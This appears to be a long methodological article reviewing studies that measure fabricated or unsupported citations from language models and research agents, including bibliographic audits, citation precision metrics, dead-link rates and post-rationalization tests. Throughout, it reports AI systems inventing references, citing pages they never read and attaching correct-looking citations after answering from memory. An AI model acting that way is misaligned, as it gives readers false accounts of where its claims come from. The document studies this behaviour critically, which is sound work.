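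The researchers first searched for each title in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove references that were probably not academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched. Cleaning up the remaining titles and searching again reduced this to 1.54%. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the rest.

The share of unmatched references stayed fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose in all four collections. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier level as ordinary error, such as misprints and works missing from the databases, and attribute the excess to language models. For example, if 1.0% of references had been unmatched before ChatGPT and 1.4% later, the estimated rate of hallucinated citations would be 0.4%. An unmatched reference from the later period would then have a 29% chance of being hallucinated (0.4/1.4),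 so the method cannot identify which ones are.

By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. That came to about 12,700 hallucinated citations that month. Zhao and colleagues projected the trend to the end of the year and estimated 146,932 for all of 2025. PubMed Central accounts for almost two-thirds of the August figure. That is too many to have come from the 10% sample alone, so the researchers must have scaled the count up to the full collection.

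The estimate assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their earlier level, but they could have increased if authors began citing more works that databases do not cover, or if databases were slow to add new papers. There is some independent evidence that language models are responsible. The excess was larger in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing, with a correlation of 0.44.

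Other features of the method make the estimate too low. It checks only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. It also accepts a title that has no record of its own if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, and some of those titles could be inventions that have spread. Zhao and colleagues consider their figure a likely lower bound. This is plausible, but it depends on ordinary errors remaining stable after 2022, which nobody can observe directly.

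Peer review catches few of these references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central and found that 85% of the estimated hallucinations were still there.

### Confirming cases by hand

Sakai and colleagues identified individual cases instead of estimating an excess. They extracted about 742,000 references from all 17,842 papers published at three computational linguistics conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. To keep the work manageable, they considered only references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv. Title matching left 4,104 suspicious references in 2,950 papers.

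The researchers then checked the suspicious references by hand and stopped at the first confirmed case in each paper. They found 295 affected papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. More than half (154) came from one conference, EMNLP 2025, where 3.7% of papers were affected. The count leaves out fabricated references attributed to other journals and conferences, so the true number is probably higher. It is also a count of papers, whereas Zhao and colleagues' rates are shares of references, so the figures are not directly comparable.

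Hand checks confirmed a hallucination in only 5% of the papers with one suspicious reference, compared with 77% of those with four or more. Extraction errors and misprints can make a real reference fail the check, but they rarely cause several failures in the same paper. An editor with limited time could start with the papers that have the most flags.

### Why the audits cannot identify the model

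Neither audit can show which model invented a reference. A published bibliography does not record whether the author used ChatGPT, a research agent or no AI, and authors may combine several tools with references they found themselves. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors can also pick up a false reference from Google Scholar or reference-management software. Signs of AI-assisted writing do not identify the model either, since an author may use one model to polish the text and another to find sources.

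Zhao and colleagues suggest that the steep rise in invented references from mid-2024 may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants. The timing fits, but more people were also using ordinary chatbots, and authors may have become less careful. Reasoning models could have become more accurate over the same period while the total number grew. To compare models, researchers have to collect citations from each one under known conditions.

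## Checking whether the source was read and supports the claim

An agent can cite a real article with a working link and still write 40% where the article reports 4%. Such errors are far more common than dead links in reports by recent models. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found that almost all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% of its citations led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 48% of cases.

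A claim can be false even when the cited page supports it, because the page itself may be wrong. A true claim may also link to a page that never mentions it. *DREAM* (2026), a framework for evaluating research agents, therefore defines factual correctness without regard to citations. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, also considers whether a source is adequate for the reader's purpose, which depends on things like its study design, its age and the population it covers.

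### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations whose source supports the attached claim. Citation recall is the share of claims that have at least one supporting citation. Suppose a road safety report has four sentences and three numbered sources:

| Sentence | Sources cited | Sources that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Protected lanes cut cyclist injuries by 40%. | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
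| The effect is largest at junctions. | 2 | 1, 2 |
| A lane costs $200,000 per kilometer. | 3 | none |
| Cyclists also feel safer. | none | 3 |

The report has four sentences and four citations. Three of the citations support their sentences, so precision is 75%. Two sentences have a supporting citation, so recall is 50%.

An agent can raise precision or recall without improving the report. Deleting the citation for the cost of a lane would raise precision to 100%, but the figure would still have no support. Citing all three sources after every sentence would raise recall to 75% and lower precision to 42% (5 of 12).

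In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues use another kind of recall, which they call citation thoroughness. They count every pairing of a sentence with a listed source that supports it, then calculate what share of those pairings the report cites. The example has five such pairings and cites three, so its thoroughness is 60%.

A fabricated citation lowers precision but may leave recall unchanged if the same sentence also cites a real source that supports the claim. An audit that reports only recall can therefore miss the fabrication.

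Neither measure reflects whether the citations are on the claims that matter. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer cites several passages for the title and for the word "novel", but none for "three months", the only thing the user wanted to know. Many easy citations like these can raise an average considerably.

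### From a report to a score

Most audits follow the same steps, and choices at every step affect the score. They split the report into claims, pair each claim with its sources, fetch the pages and have a language model judge whether each page supports the claim. They then compare a sample of the model's verdicts with human verdicts.

Pairing sentences with citations is hard because writers often put one citation at the end of a passage. Onweller and colleagues apply such a citation to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose a paragraph of four sentences ends with a link to a page that supports only the last sentence. This rule gives the paragraph one supported citation and three unsupported ones, so its precision is 25%. If the link counted only for the last sentence, precision would be 100%. Recall is 25% either way.

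*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to split a report into claims and pair each claim with the page it cites. The model also merges claims that state the same fact and cite the same page, so an agent gains nothing by repeating a claim.

The next step extracts the text of each page. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, before judging whether the pages were on topic. They do not say whether they also cut pages before judging whether they supported the claims. If they did, a claim supported only by a later part of a long page would have failed, and their support scores would be too low.

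The judge usually answers yes or no. In the same study, a claim fails if the page contradicts it, does not mention it or leaves it uncertain. An "unsupported" claim may thus be anything from a reversed finding to a detail the agent took from a different page.

Audits differ most in how well their judges agree with people. Du and colleagues compared their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human labels on 100 pairs of claims and pages. It agreed on 96% of the pairs that people considered supported and on 92% of the others. The sample is small, and if a quarter of the pairs were unsupported, the 92% would be based on only 25 cases. If these rates are accurate, though, the judge's errors have little effect on the results. The correction used for existence checkers would raise a measured precision of 78% only to 79.5%.

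The judge in DeepTRACE was less reliable. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had two people label 100 pairs and found a correlation of 0.62 between their labels and the judge's. If half of the pairs were supported and the judge erred equally in both directions, it would have agreed with people 81% of the time. The same correction would then turn a measured precision of 79% into 97%, and a measured 31% into 20%. Such errors pull every score towards 50% and make good and bad systems look more alike than they are. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts by hand to calibrate their judge but do not publish an agreement rate.

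### What the audits found

Specialists wrote the 100 research tasks in DeepResearch Bench, which cover 22 fields. Half are in English and half are in Chinese. Du and colleagues collected reports from four deep research agents in April and May 2025. They calculate citation accuracy by averaging the precision of all reports, counting a report without citations as zero. They also measure effective citations, the average number of supported claim–page pairs per report.

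Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to AI search engines and research agents and published results as of August 27, 2025. Of these, 168 were about debated issues, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields like meteorology and medicine. They collected the answers from the products' public websites, as a user would see them.

| Research agent | Accuracy, DeepResearch Bench | Effective citations per report | Accuracy, DeepTRACE | Thoroughness |
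|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 31.3 | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| Grok | 83.6% | 8.2 | – | – |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 111.2 | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 40.8 | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| You.com | – | – | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Copilot | – | – | 62.1% | 13.2% |

The two audits rank the same companies in nearly opposite orders. Perplexity's agent has the highest accuracy in the first and one of the lowest in the second, while OpenAI's goes from last to first. OpenAI had moved to GPT-5 by the second audit, and the questions, the judges and the ways of pairing claims with pages also differed. The table therefore doesn't reliably show which agent cites best, even for 2025.

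A high count of effective citations may also just reflect a long report. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) advises publishing the output's length alongside the count. Among models that searched while answering a single question, Du and colleagues found accuracies ranging from 39% for Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro to 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Perplexity's Sonar Pro reached 79%.

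Some of the DeepTRACE figures look wrong. The paper gives Gemini's accuracy as 50.3% in a table and 40.3% in the text. It also reports the share of statements in each answer that are relevant, and the share of those relevant statements that no listed source supports. For three of the seven research configurations, including OpenAI's agent, these two shares add to exactly 100%. Nothing in their definitions requires this, so the researchers may have calculated one from the other by mistake. For Perplexity's agent, listed sources failed to support 97.5% of the relevant statements, yet 58% of its citations were accurate. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were on statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question.

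*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, has 100 tasks based on requests that people made to Perplexity's agent in September and October 2025. Experts wrote an average of 39 criteria for each task, and a language model decides whether the report meets each one. About five of the 39 concern citations, mainly whether the report cites suitable primary documents, so they test the choice of sources more than whether those sources support the report's claims.

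Perplexity's own agent scored 70.5% overall, ahead of Google's at 59.0% and OpenAI's o3 agent at 52.1%. These scores combine facts, analysis, presentation and citations. Only 12% of the criteria concern citations, so an agent could lose most of the citation points and still do well overall.

Onweller and colleagues studied more recent models. They gave 14 models a search tool and questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. More than 94% of the links worked for 12 of the models. The rate at which the cited sources supported the claims ranged from 24% for OSS-120B, an open model, to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

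The paper describes a set of 130 questions, but every model's success rate in producing a cited report is a multiple of one-thirtieth, so each model may have answered only 30 questions. Pixtral Large succeeded 16.7% of the time, so in that case its 51% support score would be based on five reports.

When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suspect that models confuse facts when they have to combine too many sources. But a model that searches more may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support. The high starting percentages may also come from very few citations, since 11 out of 14 would give GPT-5.4's 78.6% and 4 out of 5 would give Claude's 80%.

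*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that between 50% and 90% of responses, depending on the model, were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. Doctors' independent assessments agreed with the automated results.

The first of these figures is high partly because a response fails if even one statement is unsupported. If each statement independently had a 95% chance of being supported, about 40% of responses with ten statements would fail. The two figures measure different things, as do per-citation and per-report rates of fabrication.

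### Pages that do not open

A page that does not open may be behind a paywall, may have been removed, or may never have existed. An audit that drops all such pages removes the fabricated citations before it calculates a score.

Suppose agents A and B each make 100 citations. Agent A has 72 supported citations, 18 unsupported ones and 10 to invented pages. Agent B has 56 supported citations, 14 unsupported ones and 30 to invented pages. If the audit drops citations to pages that do not open, both agents have a precision of 80%. If it keeps them, A scores 72% and B scores 56%.

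| Audit | What happens when a page does not open |
|---|---|
| DeepTRACE | The audit drops the page from every measure that needs its text |
| Onweller and colleagues | The citation fails the link test and probably the tests of topic and support |
| DeepResearch Bench | The formulas give no rule, but the results suggest that the audit drops many such pages |
| *DRACO* | The description of the grading does not mention opening cited pages |

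Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not extract the pages at about 15% of the addresses. They left these out, reasoning that a user probably couldn't open them either, but a user who can't open a source can't use it to verify the claim. If 15% of the citations by OpenAI's agent led to such pages, its precision over all citations would be between 67% (if none of those pages supported their claims) and 82% (if all of them did), instead of the published 79%.

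Onweller and colleagues' published algorithm runs all three tests on every citation, even when the page failed to load. With no text to read, the judge should find the claim's facts missing and fail the citation. The results are consistent with this, because the share of relevant pages is never higher than the share of working links. The method keeps fabricated citations in the score, but it also penalizes citations to real articles behind paywalls.

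There is only indirect evidence of how DeepResearch Bench counted dead links. Its formulas allow only two verdicts, "support" and "not support". Du and colleagues judged 18.6% of the claims from Google's agent unsupported. Rao and colleagues later found that 18.5% of that agent's links did not resolve in answers to the same 100 questions. If Du and colleagues had counted every dead link as unsupported, almost every page that did open would have had to support its claim, and no other audit has found a result close to that. More likely, they left out many dead links, or some of the links still worked when they checked.

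An audit can avoid the problem by calculating its percentages from all citations and reporting separately the share whose pages did not open. Checking whether those sources exist can then show how many of the pages are merely blocked or out of date.

### Sorting citations with a trace

None of these scores shows whether the agent read the page. Du and colleagues evaluate the finished report because commercial agents don't reveal how they search. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* argues, however, that a report alone doesn't adequately show how an agent searched for information.

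With a complete trace, an auditor can put every cited address into one of three classes:

- **Opened:** the agent requested the page and received its content before it wrote the citation.
- **Search only:** the address appeared in search results, but the agent never received the page itself.
- **Unseen:** the address appeared nowhere in what the agent received before it wrote the citation.

The opened rate, search-only rate and unseen rate are the percentages of citations with a web address that fall into each class, so they add up to 100%. If a report has 40 such citations, with 12 to opened pages, 26 to pages found only in search results and 2 to unseen addresses, the rates are 30%, 65% and 5%.

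The auditor should treat two addresses as matching if they differ only in a tracking tag or if one redirects to the other. A page that returned an error or a robot check does not count as opened. Addresses that appeared only in the user's question or as links on another page don't fit any of the classes exactly, and are best counted separately if there are many.

The studies by Singha Roy and colleagues and by Amani and colleagues give rough values of 19% for GPT Luna 5.6's opened rate and up to about 5% for unseen rates.

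An unseen address still needs an existence check, because the model may have reproduced a real one from its training data. The classes also don't show how closely the agent read a page. Some search tools return extracts long enough that an agent can read much of a page without opening it, and an agent can also open a page without using its contents.

The trace also allows a stricter test of support. The usual judge reads the live web page, but an auditor with a trace can give the judge only the text that the agent received. Suppose the agent received only a search excerpt describing Moreau and Lindgren's study of protected lanes in three cities, and the 40% figure appears only in the full article. A judge given the article will call the citation supported, but a judge given the excerpt will not, which shows that the agent must have taken the figure from another source or from memory.

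### Correct citations to sources the model did not use

Even if the agent received a page that supports the claim, it may have produced the claim without using that page. The citation is then correct but not faithful. Wallat and colleagues, who introduced this idea of faithfulness, also require that the source be among the documents the model retrieved. A trace can show whether the model retrieved the source, but finding out whether the source influenced the claim requires an experiment.

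In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a page that supports the answer. The model may have taken the answer from the page, or it may have answered from memory and then looked for a matching page, which they call post-rationalization. Post-rationalization can also produce a wrong citation, such as one to a page about Berlin's nightlife that merely contains the right word.

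A model that starts from memory can start from a mistake, and it will then look for a page that seems to support the mistake. Human writers also look up references for things they already know, and a reader who finds that the page supports the claim may not care how the model arrived at it. Wallat and colleagues are most concerned about law and medicine, where the documents are complex and a reader may not notice that a page doesn't fully support the claim.

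To test for post-rationalization, the researchers used Command R+, which the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved passages. They gave it real questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They then took a short phrase from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked the same question again. The model should not cite a passage because of a few words without context.

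When they added the phrase to a random passage, the model cited that passage in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for passages the model had considered relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. These rates cover only the 63 to 70% of cases in which the new answer repeated the original statement.

The claim that models add as many as 57% of their citations after the fact comes from a test designed to trick them. The figure is how often the trick worked, so it does not show that more than half of ordinary citations are unfaithful.

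*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the episode, even though the passage about Ledger was still available.

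They also measured a baseline without the added words, which the original study had not done. For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the baseline is zero. After the words were added, the model cited these passages for 9 to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set based on other web pages. For passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer, the result depends on how one counts. The model cited them somewhere in 79 to 90% of the new answers, but it had cited all of them before the change. The 55% in the original study is hard to interpret without such a comparison.

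The trap shows that a few matching words can change which passage the model cites, but it does not show that the answer came from memory. In the Joker example, the model could have read the passage about Ledger and then attached the wrong citation number. Abbas and colleagues tested where the answer came from more directly, by changing the fact in the passages and checking whether the answer changed too.

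Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They switched off the agents' own searches and gave every model the same passages. On one of the Wikipedia sets, the added words led to a citation for 14.8% of the original model's claims and for 13.6%, 13.8% and 18.6% of the agents' claims. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. The result is unsurprising, since the reward for a correct answer doesn't depend on which passage the agent cites.

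## How often search agents cite sources that do not exist

Rao and colleagues compared ten commercial systems from 2024 and 2025 on the 100 questions of DeepResearch Bench. Two are deep research agents and eight are search-augmented models. The table gives their rates of non-resolving and hallucinated URLs.

| System | Links per answer | Non-resolving URLs | Hallucinated URLs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
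| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 6.4 | 7.8% | 3.0% (1.7–4.4) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17.4 | 8.5% | 3.2% (2.4–4.1) |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 41.2 | 10.1% | 3.5% (3.0–4.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 24.3 | 5.4% | 4.6% (3.7–5.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16.1 | 5.9% | 4.8% (3.8–5.9) |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 3.4 | 5.4% | 5.4% (3.0–7.7) |
| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 3.0 | 7.4% | 7.4% (4.7–10.5) |
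| GPT-4o mini with search | 4.0 | 8.7% | 8.7% (6.0–11.4) |
| GPT-4o with search | 3.9 | 8.8% | 8.8% (6.2–11.6) |
| Google's deep research agent | 113.1 | 18.5% | 13.3% (12.7–13.9) |

Gaps in the archive could entirely account for the lowest rates. If the archive's coverage matches that of the Pew sample, correcting for missing copies lowers the rates for both Claude models and OpenAI's agent to about zero. The rates for the four GPT models don't change, because none of their dead links were stale. The range would then be 0 to 10% instead of 3 to 13%.

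The table also leaves out 13 of the 23 systems for which Rao and colleagues had answers. Claude's research agent had produced only one link, and Kimi's had no text to check. For three others, including ByteDance's Doubao agent, every link was classified as hallucinated, which Rao and colleagues took as a sign that these systems had not really searched the web. Dropping them makes sense if the data were faulty, but if the systems did invent their links, the table omits the worst cases. The ten rows total 23,269 links, fewer than half of the 53,090 the paper reports for this part of the study.

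### Rates by academic field

Rao and colleagues compared subjects using ExpertQA, which has 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. Three search-augmented models produced 168,021 links, and 8.2% of them did not resolve.

| Field | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | All links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theology | 10.2% | 11.3% | 11.7% | 11.4% |
| Classical studies | 7.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% | 11.1% |
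| Healthcare and medicine | 5.3% | 17.4% | 7.1% | 10.8% |
| Psychology | 4.6% | 14.7% | 8.6% | 10.2% |
| History | 3.9% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| Engineering and technology | 2.5% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Architecture | 2.7% | 5.0% | 6.8% | 5.5% |
| Business | 3.0% | 5.0% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| All 32 fields | 4.2% | 9.4% | 8.5% | 8.2% |

These rates cover all dead links, because Rao and colleagues do not separate stale URLs from hallucinated ones in the field results. The links for all three models also come from the search tools' records rather than the answers, so the table mostly shows how often the tools return pages that are no longer there. This fits the researchers' explanation for the high rate in medicine, which is that clinical guidelines change often and health organizations move or delete the pages that carry them.

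The rate of citations to nonexistent sources often varies more between models than between fields. Claude did worst in medicine and psychology, while GPT-5.1 did worst in classical studies. GPT-5.1 supplied half of all the links, so its results have the most influence on each field's overall rate.

Theology's top ranking is uncertain because its confidence interval, 8.1% to 14.6%, is wide enough to imply a sample of only about 360 links. The three models together returned about 77 links per question, so the theology result probably comes from about five questions. Claude's rate in medicine is much more certain, since its narrow interval implies more than 10,000 links.

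### Do research agents fabricate more?

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents have the highest hallucination rates. Of the two agents' pooled links, 10.7% were hallucinated, compared with 4.8% for the eight search-augmented models. By their test, the probability of such a gap arising by chance is below 1 in 10⁵¹.

The pooled rate mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied 11,309 of the 15,430 links. Weighting the two agents equally gives an average rate of 8.4%. Weighting the search-augmented models equally gives 5.7%, so the gap between the two groups shrinks from 5.9 percentage points to 2.7.

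Even this smaller gap is an average of two opposite results. Google's agent, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rate of 13.3%, compared with 4.8% for the same model with ordinary search. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than any of OpenAI's four search-augmented models. The difference in the pooled links is statistically significant, but two agents are too few to show how agents in general behave. Rao and colleagues note that OpenAI's agent is an exception and suggest that it may cite only pages it has visited, though they could not check this.

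They also suggest that systems with more citations make more errors per citation. That holds for Google's agent but not for the eight search-augmented models. Among those eight, the four that cited the fewest links per answer had the highest hallucination rates. All four are OpenAI models, so the pattern may have more to do with the company's search tool than with the number of links.

Pooling the links gives the share of the whole collection that is bad. Averaging the systems' rates equally describes a typical system, though an average of two systems is barely meaningful. For someone choosing a product, the relevant rate is the one for that product.

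### Newer systems and other tests

In mid-2025, Hell, Vovk and colleagues asked three systems with web search for up to 50 references on each of eight physics research projects (*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, 2026). They checked the 641 references that a human expert had not also found. ChatGPT's deep research agent did best, fabricating none of its 139. GPT-4o fabricated one of its 196 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 21 of its 306 (7%), so Gemini accounted for almost all of the overall 3% rate.

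The check may have missed some invented papers. Hell and colleagues looked up each reference by its DOI first, then by its link. If either led to an article, they counted the reference as a real paper with errors, even when the title, first author, year and journal all disagreed, as they did in 54 cases. Some of these may be real papers with a wrong DOI, but models also attach valid DOIs to invented papers, as Linardon and colleagues found with GPT-4o. If all 54 were invented, the overall fabrication rate would be 12%. The published counts do not show which systems produced these 54 references, so even the agent's rate of zero is uncertain.

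In July 2026, Hell and colleagues repeated one project with a newer model, ChatGPT Pro 5.5. All 40 references they checked were real and correct in every field. This is encouraging, but a system that fabricates 7% of its references would still produce 40 real ones in a row about 5% of the time.

In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave three open-weight models access to ten biomedical databases and asked them unsolved research questions. Of the 4,863 identifiers the models cited, 0.7% did not exist. The rate was 0.2% for DeepSeek-V4, 0.4% for Qwen3.6 and 15.3% for GLM-5.1. The overall rate is far below GLM-5.1's because that model supplied only about 3% of the citations. Weighting the three models equally gives an average of 5.3%.

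The rates are low partly because PubMed, the main index of medical papers, numbers its records roughly in sequence, so an invented number in the right range usually belongs to some article. In one of Jeong's examples, a model gave the efficacy of a COVID-19 vaccine and cited a PubMed number that passed the existence test but belongs to an eye study. Numbers in the US trial registry are much sparser, which may be why most of the invented identifiers that Jeong detected from GLM-5.1 were trial numbers.

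Among the 2026 models that Onweller and colleagues tested, 94.1% of links from Gemini 3.1 Pro worked, as did 97.2% from Claude Opus 4.6 and 100% from GPT-5.4. They counted paywalls and blocked pages as failures, so at most 5.9% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's links led to an error page. Rao and colleagues did not count blocked pages, yet they found that 18.5% of the links from Google's agent did not resolve.

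Newer models therefore probably cite fewer dead links, but Onweller and colleagues ran every model in their own research software, which may explain some of the improvement. None of these three studies tests the current versions of OpenAI's and Google's agents on Rao and colleagues' questions.

### Counting citations or reports

The per-citation rate is the share of all citations that are fabricated, and the per-report rate is the share of reports with at least one. If each of n citations has the same chance p of being fabricated, independently of the others, then

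per-report rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

OpenAI's agent hallucinates 3.5% of the URLs it cites and cites an average of 41.2 per report, so 77% of its reports would contain at least one hallucinated URL. GPT-4.1 hallucinates a larger share of its URLs, 5.4%, but cites only about 3.4 per answer, so 17% of its answers would contain at least one.

The order of the other systems also changes when we count answers with at least one fabricated link instead of individual links. GPT-4o's rate rises from 8.8% of links to 30% of answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rises from 4.6% to 68%. Google's agent includes 113 links per report, so practically every report would contain at least one fabricated link.

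A reader who follows a single link needs the per-citation rate, but a lawyer who files a whole document with a court needs the per-report rate, because one invented case can be enough for a sanction. The per-report rate tends to be higher for longer reports, though, because they contain more citations. OpenAI's agent averages about 1.4 hallucinated URLs and 37 links that resolve per report, compared with 0.2 and 3 per answer for GPT-4.1.

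### Why fabricated citations cluster

The formula overstates the per-report rate if fabricated citations cluster in the same reports. If four in five reports had none and the rest had a rate of 17.5%, the per-citation rate would still be 3.5%, but only about 20% of the reports would be affected. OpenAI's agent produced about 144 hallucinated URLs in 100 reports, while GPT-4.1 produced about 18 in 100 answers, so at most about 18 of those answers can contain one. The agent would have the lower per-report rate only if its 144 were in fewer than 18 reports, an average of more than eight in each.

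Fabricated citations probably cluster, because some questions are harder to source than others. Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, asked ChatGPT-5, with web search available, for papers on four cardiology topics. It fabricated none when asked for ten references at a time. They then asked for as many clinical studies as a published review of each topic had included, which was 11, 12, 14 and 22.

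In these longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented 10 of the 59 references (17%). Nine of those were among the last 11 references in the list of 22. Two of the four lists had no invented references, although we would expect nearly all of them to have at least one if the errors were independent. Di Febo and colleagues note that the problem arose with emerging topics. The model may have run out of suitable papers and invented others to reach the requested number.

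Published papers give mixed evidence on whether fabricated citations cluster in a few documents. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reports 13 fabricated references across 50 survey papers. Only four of the papers contain any, and two contain 11 of the 13. If the references had been distributed at random, about 11 papers would have contained at least one. But Zhao and colleagues found in a much larger audit that invented references are spread over many papers, each with a modest share. Authors edit their bibliographies before publication, so neither result shows directly how fabricated citations cluster in an agent's unedited reports.

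### Why intervals should resample reports

Clustering also makes the published confidence intervals too narrow. Rao and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the data and seeing how much the rate varies. The widths match what drawing individual links would produce. Drawing links individually treats the 4,121 links from OpenAI's agent as independent evidence, although they come from only 100 reports.

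Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the same problem with reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On one such test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct margin of error was about three times the naive one. If all reports have n links, the naive margin grows by a factor of

√(1 + (n − 1)r)

where r measures how alike the links in a report are. It is 0 if the links are independent and 1 if each report is either all good or all bad.

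In the example with one bad report in five, r is about 0.15. The margin for OpenAI's agent would grow from 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points, giving an interval from 2.0% to 5.0%. That interval includes the search-augmented models' rate of 4.8%, so the agent's lower rate could be due to chance. With the same r, the interval for Google's agent would be roughly 11% to 16%, still well above the rates of most other systems, so its poor result does not depend on the method.

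To resample 100 reports, a researcher draws 100 of them at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the links in each one. The researcher then calculates the rate, repeats the process several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results. When comparing two systems on the same questions, it is better to resample the questions and keep both systems' answers to each. Miller recommends this pairing because it removes variation caused by some questions being hard for both systems. Miller also recommends publishing the number of clusters, here the number of reports.

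Resampling does not help when there is very little data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard intervals, including those that allow for clustering, can fail with fewer than a few hundred data points. Resampling also fails when the count is zero, because every sample drawn from the 139 real references from ChatGPT's deep research agent will also contain no fabricated ones. But if 2.1% of the agent's references were fabricated, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none among 139. Clustering would make the true rate even less certain.

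### What a reported rate should state

A fabrication rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prompts. Di Febo and colleagues got rates of 0% and 17% from the same model, depending mainly on the kind of list they requested. The instructions to the model matter too. On ExpertQA, Rao and colleagues told the models to cite academic sources, which probably led the models to more journal pages than an ordinary user would see. Researchers should also report whether search was on and how often the model used it, since models with a search tool often answer without it.

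The model version and the date of the test are just as important. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% of ChatGPT's citations were hallucinated. The article appeared in October 2026, but the tests took place in August and September 2024. Of the seven librarians who tested ChatGPT, three recorded the model as some form of GPT-4o mini and the others did not identify it. A reader who saw only the publication date could mistake the figure for a result about current systems.

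In the same study, the fabrication rate depended heavily on how repeated citations were counted. ChatGPT's rate was 70% when every citation was counted and 81% when each distinct citation was counted only once. Copilot's rate rose from 42% to 73%. Ettien and colleagues found that the tools often repeated real citations and seldom repeated invented ones, so removing duplicates mostly removes real citations. Both counting methods are legitimate, but the resulting rates are not comparable.

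A model that often declines to answer can look more reliable than its answers are. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, which tested models without search, only two of the 26 models declined to give references. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2% of all responses, but it answered only about half the time, so around 20% of the references it gave were fabricated. Declining is better than inventing a reference, but studies should report both rates so that readers can see how a model achieved its score.

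Citations that nobody could check need their own category. In one check of ExpertQA links, Rao and colleagues' tool classified 20% as unknown. When the researchers opened some of these in a browser, most led to a paywall, robot check or similar barrier. They did not count these links as dead because the site works. But a robot check can appear before the site has looked for the page, so an invented address might not be counted as dead.

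The share of blocked links also varies by field. Depending on the model, 21% to 25% of architecture links returned a 403 error, compared with 3% to 9% of law links. Architecture's rate of dead links may be low partly because so many of its links could not be tested.

Finally, a study needs to report its checker's error rate by stating how many fabricated and real citations the checker misclassified in a hand-checked sample. Jeong's first pass overstated fabrication more than tenfold because it treated records as missing when a database had rejected requests sent too quickly. The first version of the survey-paper audit was wrong by a factor of more than 100.

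A complete result could be short, as in this example for an imaginary agent. In May 2026, version 3.1 of the agent received 200 published questions with search on. It searched for all but six of them and declined to answer 12. Its 188 answers contained 7,520 citations, counting repeats. Of these, 2.0% were fabricated (95% interval 1.1 to 3.1%, from resampling answers) and 6% could not be checked. Fabricated citations appeared in 31% of the answers. In a hand-checked sample, the citation checker flagged 47 of 50 fabricated citations and 1 of 400 real ones.

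## Whether reasoning models fabricate more than earlier models

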